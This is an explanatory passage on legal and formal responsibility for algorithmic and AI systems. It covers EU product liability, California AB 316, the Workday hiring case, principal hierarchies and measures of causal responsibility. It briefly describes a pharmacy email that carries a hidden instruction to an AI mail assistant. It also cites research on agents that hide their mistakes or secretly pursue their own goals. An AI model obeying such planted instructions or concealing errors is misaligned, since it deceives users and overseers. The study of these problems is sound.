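The AI Act mainly sets rules for companies and lets regulators penalize them for breaking those rules. It gives an injured person no general right to compensation. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to make compensation easier to obtain, but only the new Product Liability Directive became law. The Commission withdrew the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

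The Product Liability Directive covers software as well as physical goods, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products remain under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones.

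Several rules in the EU Product Liability Directive make it harder for companies in a chain to blame each other. According to a European Parliament summary, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, if the component was added under the product maker's control and made the product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer may have to pay. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* adds that several companies can be jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

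Suppose quarantining the reminder delayed the patient's treatment and caused lasting injury. If the filter was defective because of the model, the patient could sue the vendor, the model's maker or both. A court could order the companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If the technology made the case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume that the filter was defective or that the defect caused the injury. The companies could try to rebut that presumption.

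The patient would still have a difficult case, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and people know that mail filters make mistakes. In most countries, a manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

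A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that appeared after the product's release, but it can be if an update within its control, or the lack of one, caused the defect. Even changes that a system makes by continuing to learn can count as a substantial modification, according to DataGuidance.

The directive does not cover every loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear their AI agent's losses. The clinic could not use the directive to recover its fee for the missed appointment, because that loss is also financial.

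The directive also mostly leaves out deployers. Its list of liable businesses on EUR-Lex includes manufacturers, importers, distributors and providers of related services, but not businesses that only use a product. If the patient sued the employer for never checking the quarantine, national law would decide the case, and the patient would usually have to prove that the employer was at fault and that the fault caused the harm.

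The withdrawn directive was meant to help with such claims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. Without the directive, a deployer can still benefit from how hard it is to prove what happened inside a system that other companies built.

Some politicians want to revive the rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate, including over harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive would probably not cover a system that its maker had not yet released. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties were split over the rules in October 2026. A Green member of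 the Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Product liability law already covers exploding chargers and will soon cover software, so the stronger case for new rules concerns financial losses and careless deployers.

Governments are also putting the Product Liability Directive into national law at different speeds. In the summer of 2026, with less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress.

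### California's AB 316

A defendant might also blame the software rather than another company. California has prohibited this defence since 1 January 2026. Under AB 316, codified as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts says some developers had tried this argument. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it.

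The law applies to model makers, vendors and deployers alike, so none of them can argue in their defense that the model quarantined the reminder autonomously. This addresses the problem Nissenbaum called "the computer as scapegoat". But the law creates no new duty of care, and the patient would still need a legal basis for the claim.

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The vendor could blame the model's maker for the update, and the maker could blame the vendor for not testing it. A jury might then have to divide the fault between them, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and the driver.

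A company that cannot argue "the AI did it" can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, and this foreseeability defence may prove more important. It is close to Matthias's argument for responsibility gaps. Courts will have to decide whether liability requires that the company could have foreseen the particular mistake or only mistakes of that kind.

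## Who acts for whom: principals and agents

Each company in the employer's mail-filter chain does work for another, and the filter is meant to serve the employees whose mail it sorts. In such relationships, economists call the party who wants a task done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent usually knows more about the task than the principal, has interests of its own, and does much of the work unobserved.

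A homeowner who hires a roofer may be unable to tell whether the old roof needed replacing, or whether the roofer skimped on the new one. The owner can get a second opinion, inspect the work or hold back part of the payment. All take money or effort, so some loss usually remains. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls the gap between what the principal intended and what happens "agency loss".

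Principal-agent theory helps predict where a task will go wrong. It doesn't settle who is to blame, since a principal who could easily have checked the work may be as much at fault as the agent.

### The links in Gmail

Recipients let the operator sort their mail. They see the spam that reaches their inbox, but few look at what the filter removed, so they notice missed spam much more often than legitimate mail removed by mistake.

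Suppose a mail company can choose between two thresholds for its spam filter. Recipients mind losing a wanted message ten times as much as receiving a piece of spam. They notice and complain about all the spam in their inboxes but only one in ten lost messages, and they complain ten times as strongly about a lost message as about a piece of spam.

| Per 1,000 messages | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
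|---|---:|---:|
| Spam in the inbox | 20 | 5 |
| Wanted messages lost | 1 | 4 |
| Cost to recipients | 20 + 10 = 30 | 5 + 40 = 45 |
| Cost the company hears about | 20 + 1 = 21 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

The lenient threshold is better for recipients, but a company that tries to minimise complaints will choose the strict one. Staff who care about patients will still make this choice if they assume that the complaints they receive are a fair sample of the filter's mistakes.

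The operator is in turn the principal of its engineers. Managers can set goals and limits, but they cannot review every signal and weight. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) models a similar relationship, in which an agent designs a prediction algorithm to suit its own preferences within limits set by a principal. For example, a lender might design a risk model that understates credit risk so that it can take on more debt than its regulator wants. An engineer whose bonus depended on the amount of spam blocked would have a similar reason to prefer the strict threshold, and could defend it with accurate figures.

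It is less obvious that the filter is the operator's agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) does treat people as principals and algorithmic systems as their agents. The paper considers a system more of an agent the more it works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a person in between, behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and plans ahead. A spam filter does the first three to some extent but hardly plans.

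The filter also has no interests, unless one counts the score that engineers trained it to maximise. If that score rewards agreement with users' flags, the filter can do exactly what it was trained to do and still lose the clinic's reminder. The operator cannot improve it by offering a bonus. Someone has to change the training objective or the threshold, so responsibility returns to the engineers and their managers.

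On the sending side, a political campaign hires a mailing service to deliver its messages. The service knows how careful its other customers are, but the campaign usually doesn't. If the service charges by the message, it has a reason to accept a client with a bought address list, even if complaints about that client damage the reputation of an IP address that several customers share. A careful campaign sharing that address may notice only that donations have fallen. A campaign that bought the list has little reason to blame the service for using it.

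### What a person does by flagging a message

A click on "Report spam" looks like an instruction to the operator, but it also looks like unpaid work for the operator. The law of agency provides a way to test both descriptions. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, sets out four elements from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law:

1. The principal shows that it wants the agent to act for it.
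2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The principal has a right to control the agent.
4. The agent agrees, or simply performs the service.

All four are present for the reader's own mailbox. The reader asks the operator to remove the clinic's newsletter, the operator does so for the reader's benefit, and the reader can reverse the decision by pressing "Not spam". The reader is therefore a principal, and is partly responsible if a reminder from the clinic to that reader later fails to reach the inbox.

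The relationship does not extend to other people's mail. The newsletter readers never asked the operator to filter the patient's messages, and they cannot control how much their flags count when it does.

It is a little more accurate to describe readers as the operator's unpaid agents. The operator provides the button and benefits from the labels. But it has no right to tell readers which messages to report, and most readers think they are acting only for themselves. The data supplier's workers, who label emails according to written instructions, are much clearer examples of agents.

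A reader's click thus instructs the operator about that reader's own mailbox and gives it evidence about everyone else's. The operator cannot excuse the patient's missed appointment by saying that it followed readers' instructions, because they gave none about the patient's mail. It also cannot blame readers for careless labelling, because they did not know they were labelling.

### Secrecy and the pattern of errors

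The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2026) extend principal-agent theory to secrecy about algorithms. They treat public agencies, and companies that decide on jobs, credit, housing or education, as agents of the public, because the law requires them to respect public aims such as non-discrimination. The public sees the decisions but not the choices behind them. An organisation can save money by using a poor algorithm and use secrecy to hide how poor it is.

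Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the algorithm or that people would game it. Cofone and Strandburg think both risks are often exaggerated. Gaming is a serious threat only if the algorithm relies on imperfect signals, if people can change the signals the organisation discloses, if doing so is worth the effort and expense, and if the change makes people look more deserving without making them so.

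Spam filtering can meet all four conditions. If Google published the exact wording its filter looks for, spammers could rewrite their messages in seconds. But error rates are much harder to exploit. A spammer who knew that a filter loses 2 per cent of medical reminders still wouldn't know how to get spam past it.

Cofone and Strandburg would therefore start by requiring organisations to disclose how often each kind of mistake happens to each group. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. If an algorithm is wrong about 3 per cent of people in a group that makes up 78 per cent of applicants, and about 35 per cent of everyone else, its overall error rate is only about 10 per cent.

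If mistakes are rare in every group, there is little reason to suspect self-serving design. If they are common in every group, the organisation should have to justify using the algorithm at all. If most mistakes are of one kind, it matters whom they harm. An employer with plenty of applicants loses little by rejecting good ones but has to pay for interviews with bad ones, so it may tolerate many wrongful rejections. Cofone and Strandburg are most suspicious when such mistakes fall on a group with little power to complain. A court or regulator would then presume that the organisation owed further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut.

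Without such a rule, disclosure can take years of litigation. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes the insurer UnitedHealth's long effort to limit what it had to reveal about its nH Predict algorithm. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board.

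A pattern of errors needs explaining, but it does not prove a motive. If two groups differ in how often their members repay loans, even a well-calibrated credit score built in good faith will generally produce different error rates for them. Measuring errors also requires a record of the right answers. A mail company could not use flags as that record, because they may contain the bias it is looking for. It would have to ask a sample of recipients which messages, including those in the spam folder, they wanted.

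### Who can be a principal

The public is an unusual principal, because nobody can take it to court. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, argue that an agent must answer to a person or organisation that others can sue and hold liable. A machine may monitor and correct another machine, but it cannot be its principal, because it has no legal standing. If a second program checked the spam filter, the filter's principal would still have to be a person or organisation, such as the operator.

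A principal also has to know that it is one, or it will not oversee anything. Kacianka and colleagues use the Uber crash in Arizona to show how unclear it can be who the principal is. They identify the car as the agent, its video and logs as its account of what happened, and the suspension of Uber's test fleet as the sanction. But the principal could be Uber, the safety driver or a regulator, and each might judge the car differently. A regulator might care about safe roads, while Uber might want to avoid a public relations disaster. Although anyone could sue the newsletter readers, they are not principals of the pooled filter, because they do not know they have anything to oversee.

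The requirement of liability seems too strict. The paper's examples of principals include citizens who transfer power to a government, but nobody can sue an electorate for choosing badly. The argument better supports the weaker rule that any chain of delegation involving machines must include someone a court can hold liable.

Some writers prefer not to call software an agent because the word distracts from the people who made it. Chan and colleagues agree that those people remain responsible, but point out that calling something an agent does not excuse its principal. An employee is an agent, yet the employer can be liable for negligent hiring when the employee causes harm. Chan and colleagues also worry that people who insist software is fully under its designers' control will fail to notice when it isn't. Their argument about the concept is sound, but it cannot stop companies from misusing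 the word. California's lawmakers responded to that risk by banning the defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Calling someone an agent often matters in law because the principal may then have to pay for what the agent did, but in *Mobley v. Workday* it matters because the agent itself could be liable.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. According to Chang, every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. US employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so he argued that these laws covered Workday too.

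Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she accepted that Workday could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In her July 2024 ruling, she read the complaint as describing software that was "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than mechanically applying employers' criteria. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue claims of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

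Control is the hardest of the four elements to establish here, because employers cannot inspect the rules Workday's software uses. Chang argues that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, even if it seldom uses that right. An employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract.

This reply could imply that every supplier is an agent, since any customer can end a contract with a supplier. Chang limits it by asking how much weight the product carries in the decision. A vendor that scores applicants would be an agent, while one that only stores their applications would not. The European judges in the SCHUFA case made a similar distinction when they asked whether lenders relied strongly on a credit score.

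In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Mobley had met a "low bar". Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, but the court disagreed.

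On 22 June 2026 the judge let most of the newer claims go ahead too. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one alleges the software uses signs such as gaps in employment history as proxies for disability. She also held that California law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

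On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge not to certify wider classes of applicants and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

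If that comparison is right, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. The comparison is crude, though, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful anyway, and a feature could still change which applicants succeed. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was the employers' agent.

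### AI agents with several principals

Mobley's case concerns a company acting for other companies. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Lawyers still borrow ideas from agency law for AI agents because people increasingly give such software a goal and let it choose the steps.

The law usually analyses agency between one principal and one agent at a time. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts this with an AI agent, whose behaviour depends at once on the companies that train and host it, the developers who build on it, the suppliers of its tools, and the user. An assistant that manages the patient's mail might receive conflicting instructions from several of these parties.

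Model makers have tried to deal with this by ranking the parties. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. An operator is a business or person that builds a product on Claude, as the mail company would if it built the patient's assistant that way. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, then operators, then users, but the ranking is not strict, and Claude should refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly puts OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

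Suppose the mail company tells the assistant to put offers from partner pharmacies at the top of the inbox, while the patient tells it to hide all advertising. One pharmacy also hides an instruction in its email for the assistant to mark the message as urgent. Under both sets of guidelines, the hidden instruction has no authority by default. The mail company's instruction would often override the patient's, though Anthropic does not let operators turn Claude against users' basic interests.

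These rankings specify whose instructions the software should follow, but they do not determine who is liable when following those instructions causes harm. The companies that wrote the rankings put themselves at the top, and a court does not have to accept that order.

A ranking of principals would not have helped Gmail's users, because the patient and the newsletter readers are all principals of the same operator and have equal standing. They want different things from the operator, so it can satisfy most of them and still fail one badly.

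The clinic has a different problem because it is not the operator's principal. A filter that pleased every account holder by hiding mail from a wanted but easily forgotten sender would look like a success in principal-agent terms. Anthropic's constitution partly allows for outsiders by distinguishing the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider. That gives a clinic some consideration but no right to an explanation. The Ninth Circuit based its reasoning on the lack of a relationship between Google and the RNC, which leaves senders in a similar position.

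The theory also assumes that the principal can reward or punish the agent. Cranefield and Oren (2026) suggest in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that a rational software agent would work harder on goals it must answer for, to avoid sanctions. This would work only if someone had designed the agent to avoid sanctions, and a badly designed agent might do so by hiding its mistakes. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies the theory to such concealment, including cases in which a language model secretly pursues its own goals.

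Cranefield and Oren also describe remedies that do not depend on punishment, such as correcting an error, compensating the victim and preventing a repetition. Engineers can correct a spam filter that a fine would not deter, but someone with money has to compensate a patient who was harmed.

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with AI agents, because the agents act very quickly and often make decisions people cannot interpret. He calls for new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' actions visible and establish who is liable for them. For the patient's mail assistant, one such arrangement might be a log of whose instruction led to each action, which the patient could read without the mail company's permission.

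## Measuring each party's share

A log of whose instructions led to each action would show who took part in a decision, but not how much each party contributed. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring these contributions. Most measure causal responsibility, and they can give very different results for the same event.

Suppose a mail company blocks a sender's messages to everyone once 300 people have flagged them. Four hundred people flag the sender's newsletter, and the company blocks the sender.

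### Degree of responsibility

If any one of these people had not flagged the newsletter, 399 flags would have remained and the company would still have blocked the sender. By the simplest test of causation, then, no single flag caused anything. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this conclusion by counting how much else would have to change before one party's action became decisive:

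degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this party. A party that did not help cause the outcome gets 0.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

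In the mail example, 100 other flags would have to disappear before the remaining 300 were just enough. Each flagger's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The company's choice of threshold has a degree of 1, because raising it to 500 would alone have changed the result.

These figures assume that the company could only set the threshold at 300 or 500. If it could have chosen any number, it could have chosen 400, which would still have blocked the sender but made every flag necessary. Because this requires only one change, each flagger's degree of responsibility rises from 1/101 to 1/2, although nobody has behaved differently.

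*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a similar oddity in voting. One voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first voter could split the 1,000 votes evenly, that one change would make the single vote decisive, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Anyone using the formula has to decide which alternatives were realistic.

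A party's degree of responsibility also depends on how detailed the model is. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If the model records only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree can rise to 1 and Billy's falls to 0.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, was originally a way to divide the benefits of cooperation. To apply it to the blocked newsletter, imagine that the parties join one at a time in a random order. The party whose arrival completes a group large enough to block the sender gets the credit for that order. A party's share is its average contribution over all possible orders:

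share of party i = average of [v(earlier parties and i) − v(earlier parties)]

Here v is 1 if a group is enough to block the sender and 0 if it is not.

Suppose blocking requires both the company's participation and at least 300 flaggers. The company then gets the credit only if at least 300 flaggers joined before it. It is equally likely to find any number of flaggers from 0 to 400 already there, and 101 of those 401 numbers are high enough:

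company's share = 101 ÷ 401 ≈ 25%

each flagger's share = (300 ÷ 401) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.19%

| | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each flagger | 1/101 (about 0.01) | 0.19% |
| All 400 flaggers added together | 3.96 | 74.8% |
| Company | 1 | 25.2% |
| Total | 4.96 | 100% |

The measures disagree because they count different things. A degree of responsibility reflects how close a party came to being decisive, given what everyone else did. Several parties can have a degree of 1, so adding the degrees makes little sense. The Shapley value divides one outcome among everybody, so a larger share for the company leaves less for the flaggers. The degree is more useful for finding who could have prevented the block, and the Shapley value for splitting a bill. A jury's percentages also add up to 100, but jurors consider how badly each party behaved as well as what it caused.

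The company's Shapley share also depends on how many people flag. With n flags and a threshold of t, it is:

(n − t + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

The company's share would be 92.5 per cent if 4,000 people had flagged the newsletter, but 0.3 per cent if exactly 300 had. With 300, its share would be the same as each flagger's, because every party would have been equally necessary. It is hard to accept that the company is so much less responsible for its own rule because fewer people flagged the newsletter.

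The share changes again if one counts the parties differently. Suppose the company consists of engineers who wrote the rule and managers who approved it, and that blocking required both groups. Counted separately, each group has about 22 per cent, which gives the company about 44 per cent in total, compared with 25 per cent when it counts as one party. A critic could therefore increase the company's share by counting its departments separately.

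### The human share of a decision made with a machine

These two calculations look back at one event in which everyone's actions are known. A company planning to hire reviewers for its filter would want to know how much they are likely to contribute on average. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, reject the 1/(1 + k) formula for this purpose and use information theory instead. When a person makes the final decision, their measure is:

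human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(X) is the entropy of the decision, a standard measure of its uncertainty, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the recommendation is known. The human share is 0 if the recommendation always reveals what the person will do, and 100 per cent if it gives no information about the decision.

For example, suppose a filter recommends blocking half of all messages and delivering the other half. A reviewer follows 90 per cent of each kind of recommendation. H(X) is then 1, because the reviewer blocks half the messages overall, and the human share is:

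−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 47%

If the reviewer follows 99 per cent of the recommendations, the share falls to about 8 per cent.

Douer and Meyer used the measure to predict how much a perfectly rational person would contribute to a decision about whether an autonomous weapon should fire. If the person and the machine have the same priorities, and the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the human share falls below 20 per cent. If the machine is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. An operator who must authorise every strike and has full power to refuse could therefore contribute almost nothing.

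*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared such predictions with real behaviour. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. The lengths were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the other half. Each student worked with both a more accurate machine and a less accurate one.

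Another 30 students then did the hard version with two capable machines. One machine caught nearly every defect but also rejected 65 per cent of the good items.

| Experiment | Student's own ability | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | Low | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
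| 1 | High | More accurate | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | Low | More accurate | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | Low | Capable but very cautious | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, but students with low ability contributed three or four times as much as predicted when they had an accurate machine with the same priorities. They overrated their own judgement, and in the first experiment they would have done better to follow the light every time, so a larger human share is not always an improvement.

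These students trusted the machine too little, the opposite of automation bias. However, they had one simple task and learned after each item whether they had been right. A reviewer with 24 seconds for each message and no feedback on past mistakes might behave differently.

The students' ratings of their own contributions closely followed the measured shares, although the students seem to have based these ratings more on how good the machine appeared than on how much they had contributed.

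The measure is of limited use for checking on reviewers because it cannot distinguish a reviewer who obeys the filter from one who independently agrees with it. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a filter and a reviewer each judge 95 per cent of messages correctly, making their mistakes independently. The human share would be only about 45 per cent even if the reviewer never saw the filter's recommendations, because the two would usually agree. It would be 100 per cent if the reviewer decided by tossing a coin.

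### Formal measures of blame

None of these measures accounts for what people knew, what their duties were or whether the result was fair. The 400 flaggers would have the same shares if the sender were a fraudster and their flags had helped other people.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

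By this measure, a reader who thinks a flag affects only their own inbox bears no blame for the block. A competitor who is certain that exactly 299 other people will flag has a degree of blame of 1. Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what someone should have known, which matters for a doctor who never learned of a drug's well-known side effects and for a mail company that never studied its own threshold.

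Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with what else the person could have done, and make allowance for the cost of the alternative:

blameworthiness = extra risk × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

The extra risk is how much more likely the action made the harm than the alternative would have. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost, or zero if it would have cost less. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less a high cost excuses the action. The final score is the highest score across the available alternatives. Counting cost this way explains why we hardly blame someone who could have saved another person only by dying.

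Suppose a threshold of 300 gives a 60 per cent chance of blocking a sender whose mail people want, and a threshold of 500 gives a 10 per cent chance. The higher threshold also lets through more spam, at a cost of 20 units. If N is 100, the company's blameworthiness for keeping the lower threshold is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If N is 40, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is partly subjective, so the company and the sender could agree on every fact and still disagree about the score.

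The formula also works poorly when many people contribute to an outcome. If each of the 400 flaggers is certain that the other 399 will flag, none of them can change the result, so each has a blameworthiness of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which could have limited its catch and so has a blameworthiness close to 1. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes dividing a group's blame among its members by the Shapley value. This makes sense for fishermen who could have agreed on a quota, but less sense for newsletter readers who didn't know they were acting together.

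Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had their action been unable to affect it. Someone clearing out an inbox would have flagged the newsletter even if that could not affect other people's mail, so they did not intend the block. A competitor trying to damage the sender did intend it, because they would not have flagged the newsletter without that effect.

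### Responsibility among several AI agents

Developers face a similar problem when several AI agents work on one task, because a mistake in the final result may have begun many steps earlier. Some developers want to know which agent to repair, while others want to divide a reward among the agents during training.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the Shapley value to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have had an 80 per cent chance of stopping and the second a 40 per cent chance. If both had braked, the risk of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The cars' shares are:

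first car = ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car = ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of preventing the crash. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is a risk that neither car could have removed. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to define moral responsibility. *CARGO* (2026), which is also about driving, similarly defines responsibility by the risk that a safer action would have avoided. It calls helping or hindering other agents "contribution" and treats it separately.

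*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward among language-model agents, with a negative share for an agent that made the result worse. Calculating such shares usually requires running altered versions of the system. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that these runs replace the events being explained, since an agent's contribution depends on how the other agents actually used its work.

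Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested whether language models could find the source of each of 220 failures by reading complete records of what the agents had done. Even when the models had the correct answer to the original task, the best method of reading the records found the responsible agent 65.9 per cent of the time and the decisive step 30.3 per cent of the time. With little more than the agents' outputs, those figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. The tests used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

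The human experts who labelled the failures did not always agree at first either, partly because deciding who is responsible requires a rule about duties. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, an agent whose job is to check facts is responsible if it misses a fact that another agent invented. This rule helps a developer who wants to improve the checking, but applied to people, it would make the mail company's reviewer a moral crumple zone.

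Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility rather than naming a single culprit. Two agents that each gave a command sufficient to cause an accident get 1/2 each, and an agent that only passed on another's instruction is labelled as having done so. They also report separately whether each party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach made a difference and what harm followed. They can therefore find that an agent broke a rule but changed nothing. They offer these findings as evidence for people and courts to weigh. Cranefield and Oren likewise treat attribution as only one stage of accountability.

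Some failures have no single source. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents can together produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. Ordinary software can fail in the same way. For example, the model maker's update gave all mail higher scores, and the vendor kept its old threshold. Either company could have prevented the extra losses, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 50 per cent. Neither figure shows which company should have tested the combination.

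## Maps of responsibility

The model's maker and the software vendor could each have prevented the employer from losing the extra mail, but nobody had assigned either of them to test the new model with the old threshold. They might have noticed this before the update if they had drawn up a responsibility map, a diagram or table that shows which party is responsible for what, in which sense, and to whom. Researchers have designed several kinds of map for algorithmic systems, and banks and other organisations already keep simpler ones.

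### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal is based on the view that an algorithmic system includes people as well as code. In *The Algorithms Beat*, a guide for journalists, Diakopoulos argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires understanding how its designers, operators, owners and maintainers exercise power through it.

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when the harm is plain. Diakopoulos and a colleague found that people waited longer for an Uber in parts of Washington, DC, where more people of colour lived, even after allowing for income, poverty and population density. They could not attribute the difference to Uber's software alone, because drivers' behaviour and possible biases also affect waiting times. In another of his examples, the company behind a score that predicts reoffending had calibrated separate versions for men and women, but Broward County in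 Florida used the men's version for both. A map of responsibility would not only list the company and the county as contributors but also state who had to pick the right version and who had to check.

Diakopoulos does not propose a map in that guide. *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (2018) comes closer. It asks organisations to state who is responsible if an algorithm harms users, who can decide on changes, and what roles are held by the people who directly control it. It also calls for each organisation to make someone responsible for remedying such harm promptly. *Towards accountability in the use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), a conference poster, diagrams the relationship, with arrows showing what a human agent delegates to an artificial one. The most detailed proposals have come from computer scientists in Munich and a group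 of engineers, lawyers and philosophers in York.

### Causal diagrams

The Munich proposal starts from the idea that nobody can be accountable for something they had no part in causing. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, take a definition of accountability from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg. An agent has to account to a principal for some area of activity, and the principal can demand an explanation and punish the agent for refusing to give one. They turn the definition into a pattern:

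agent's action → mediator → effect

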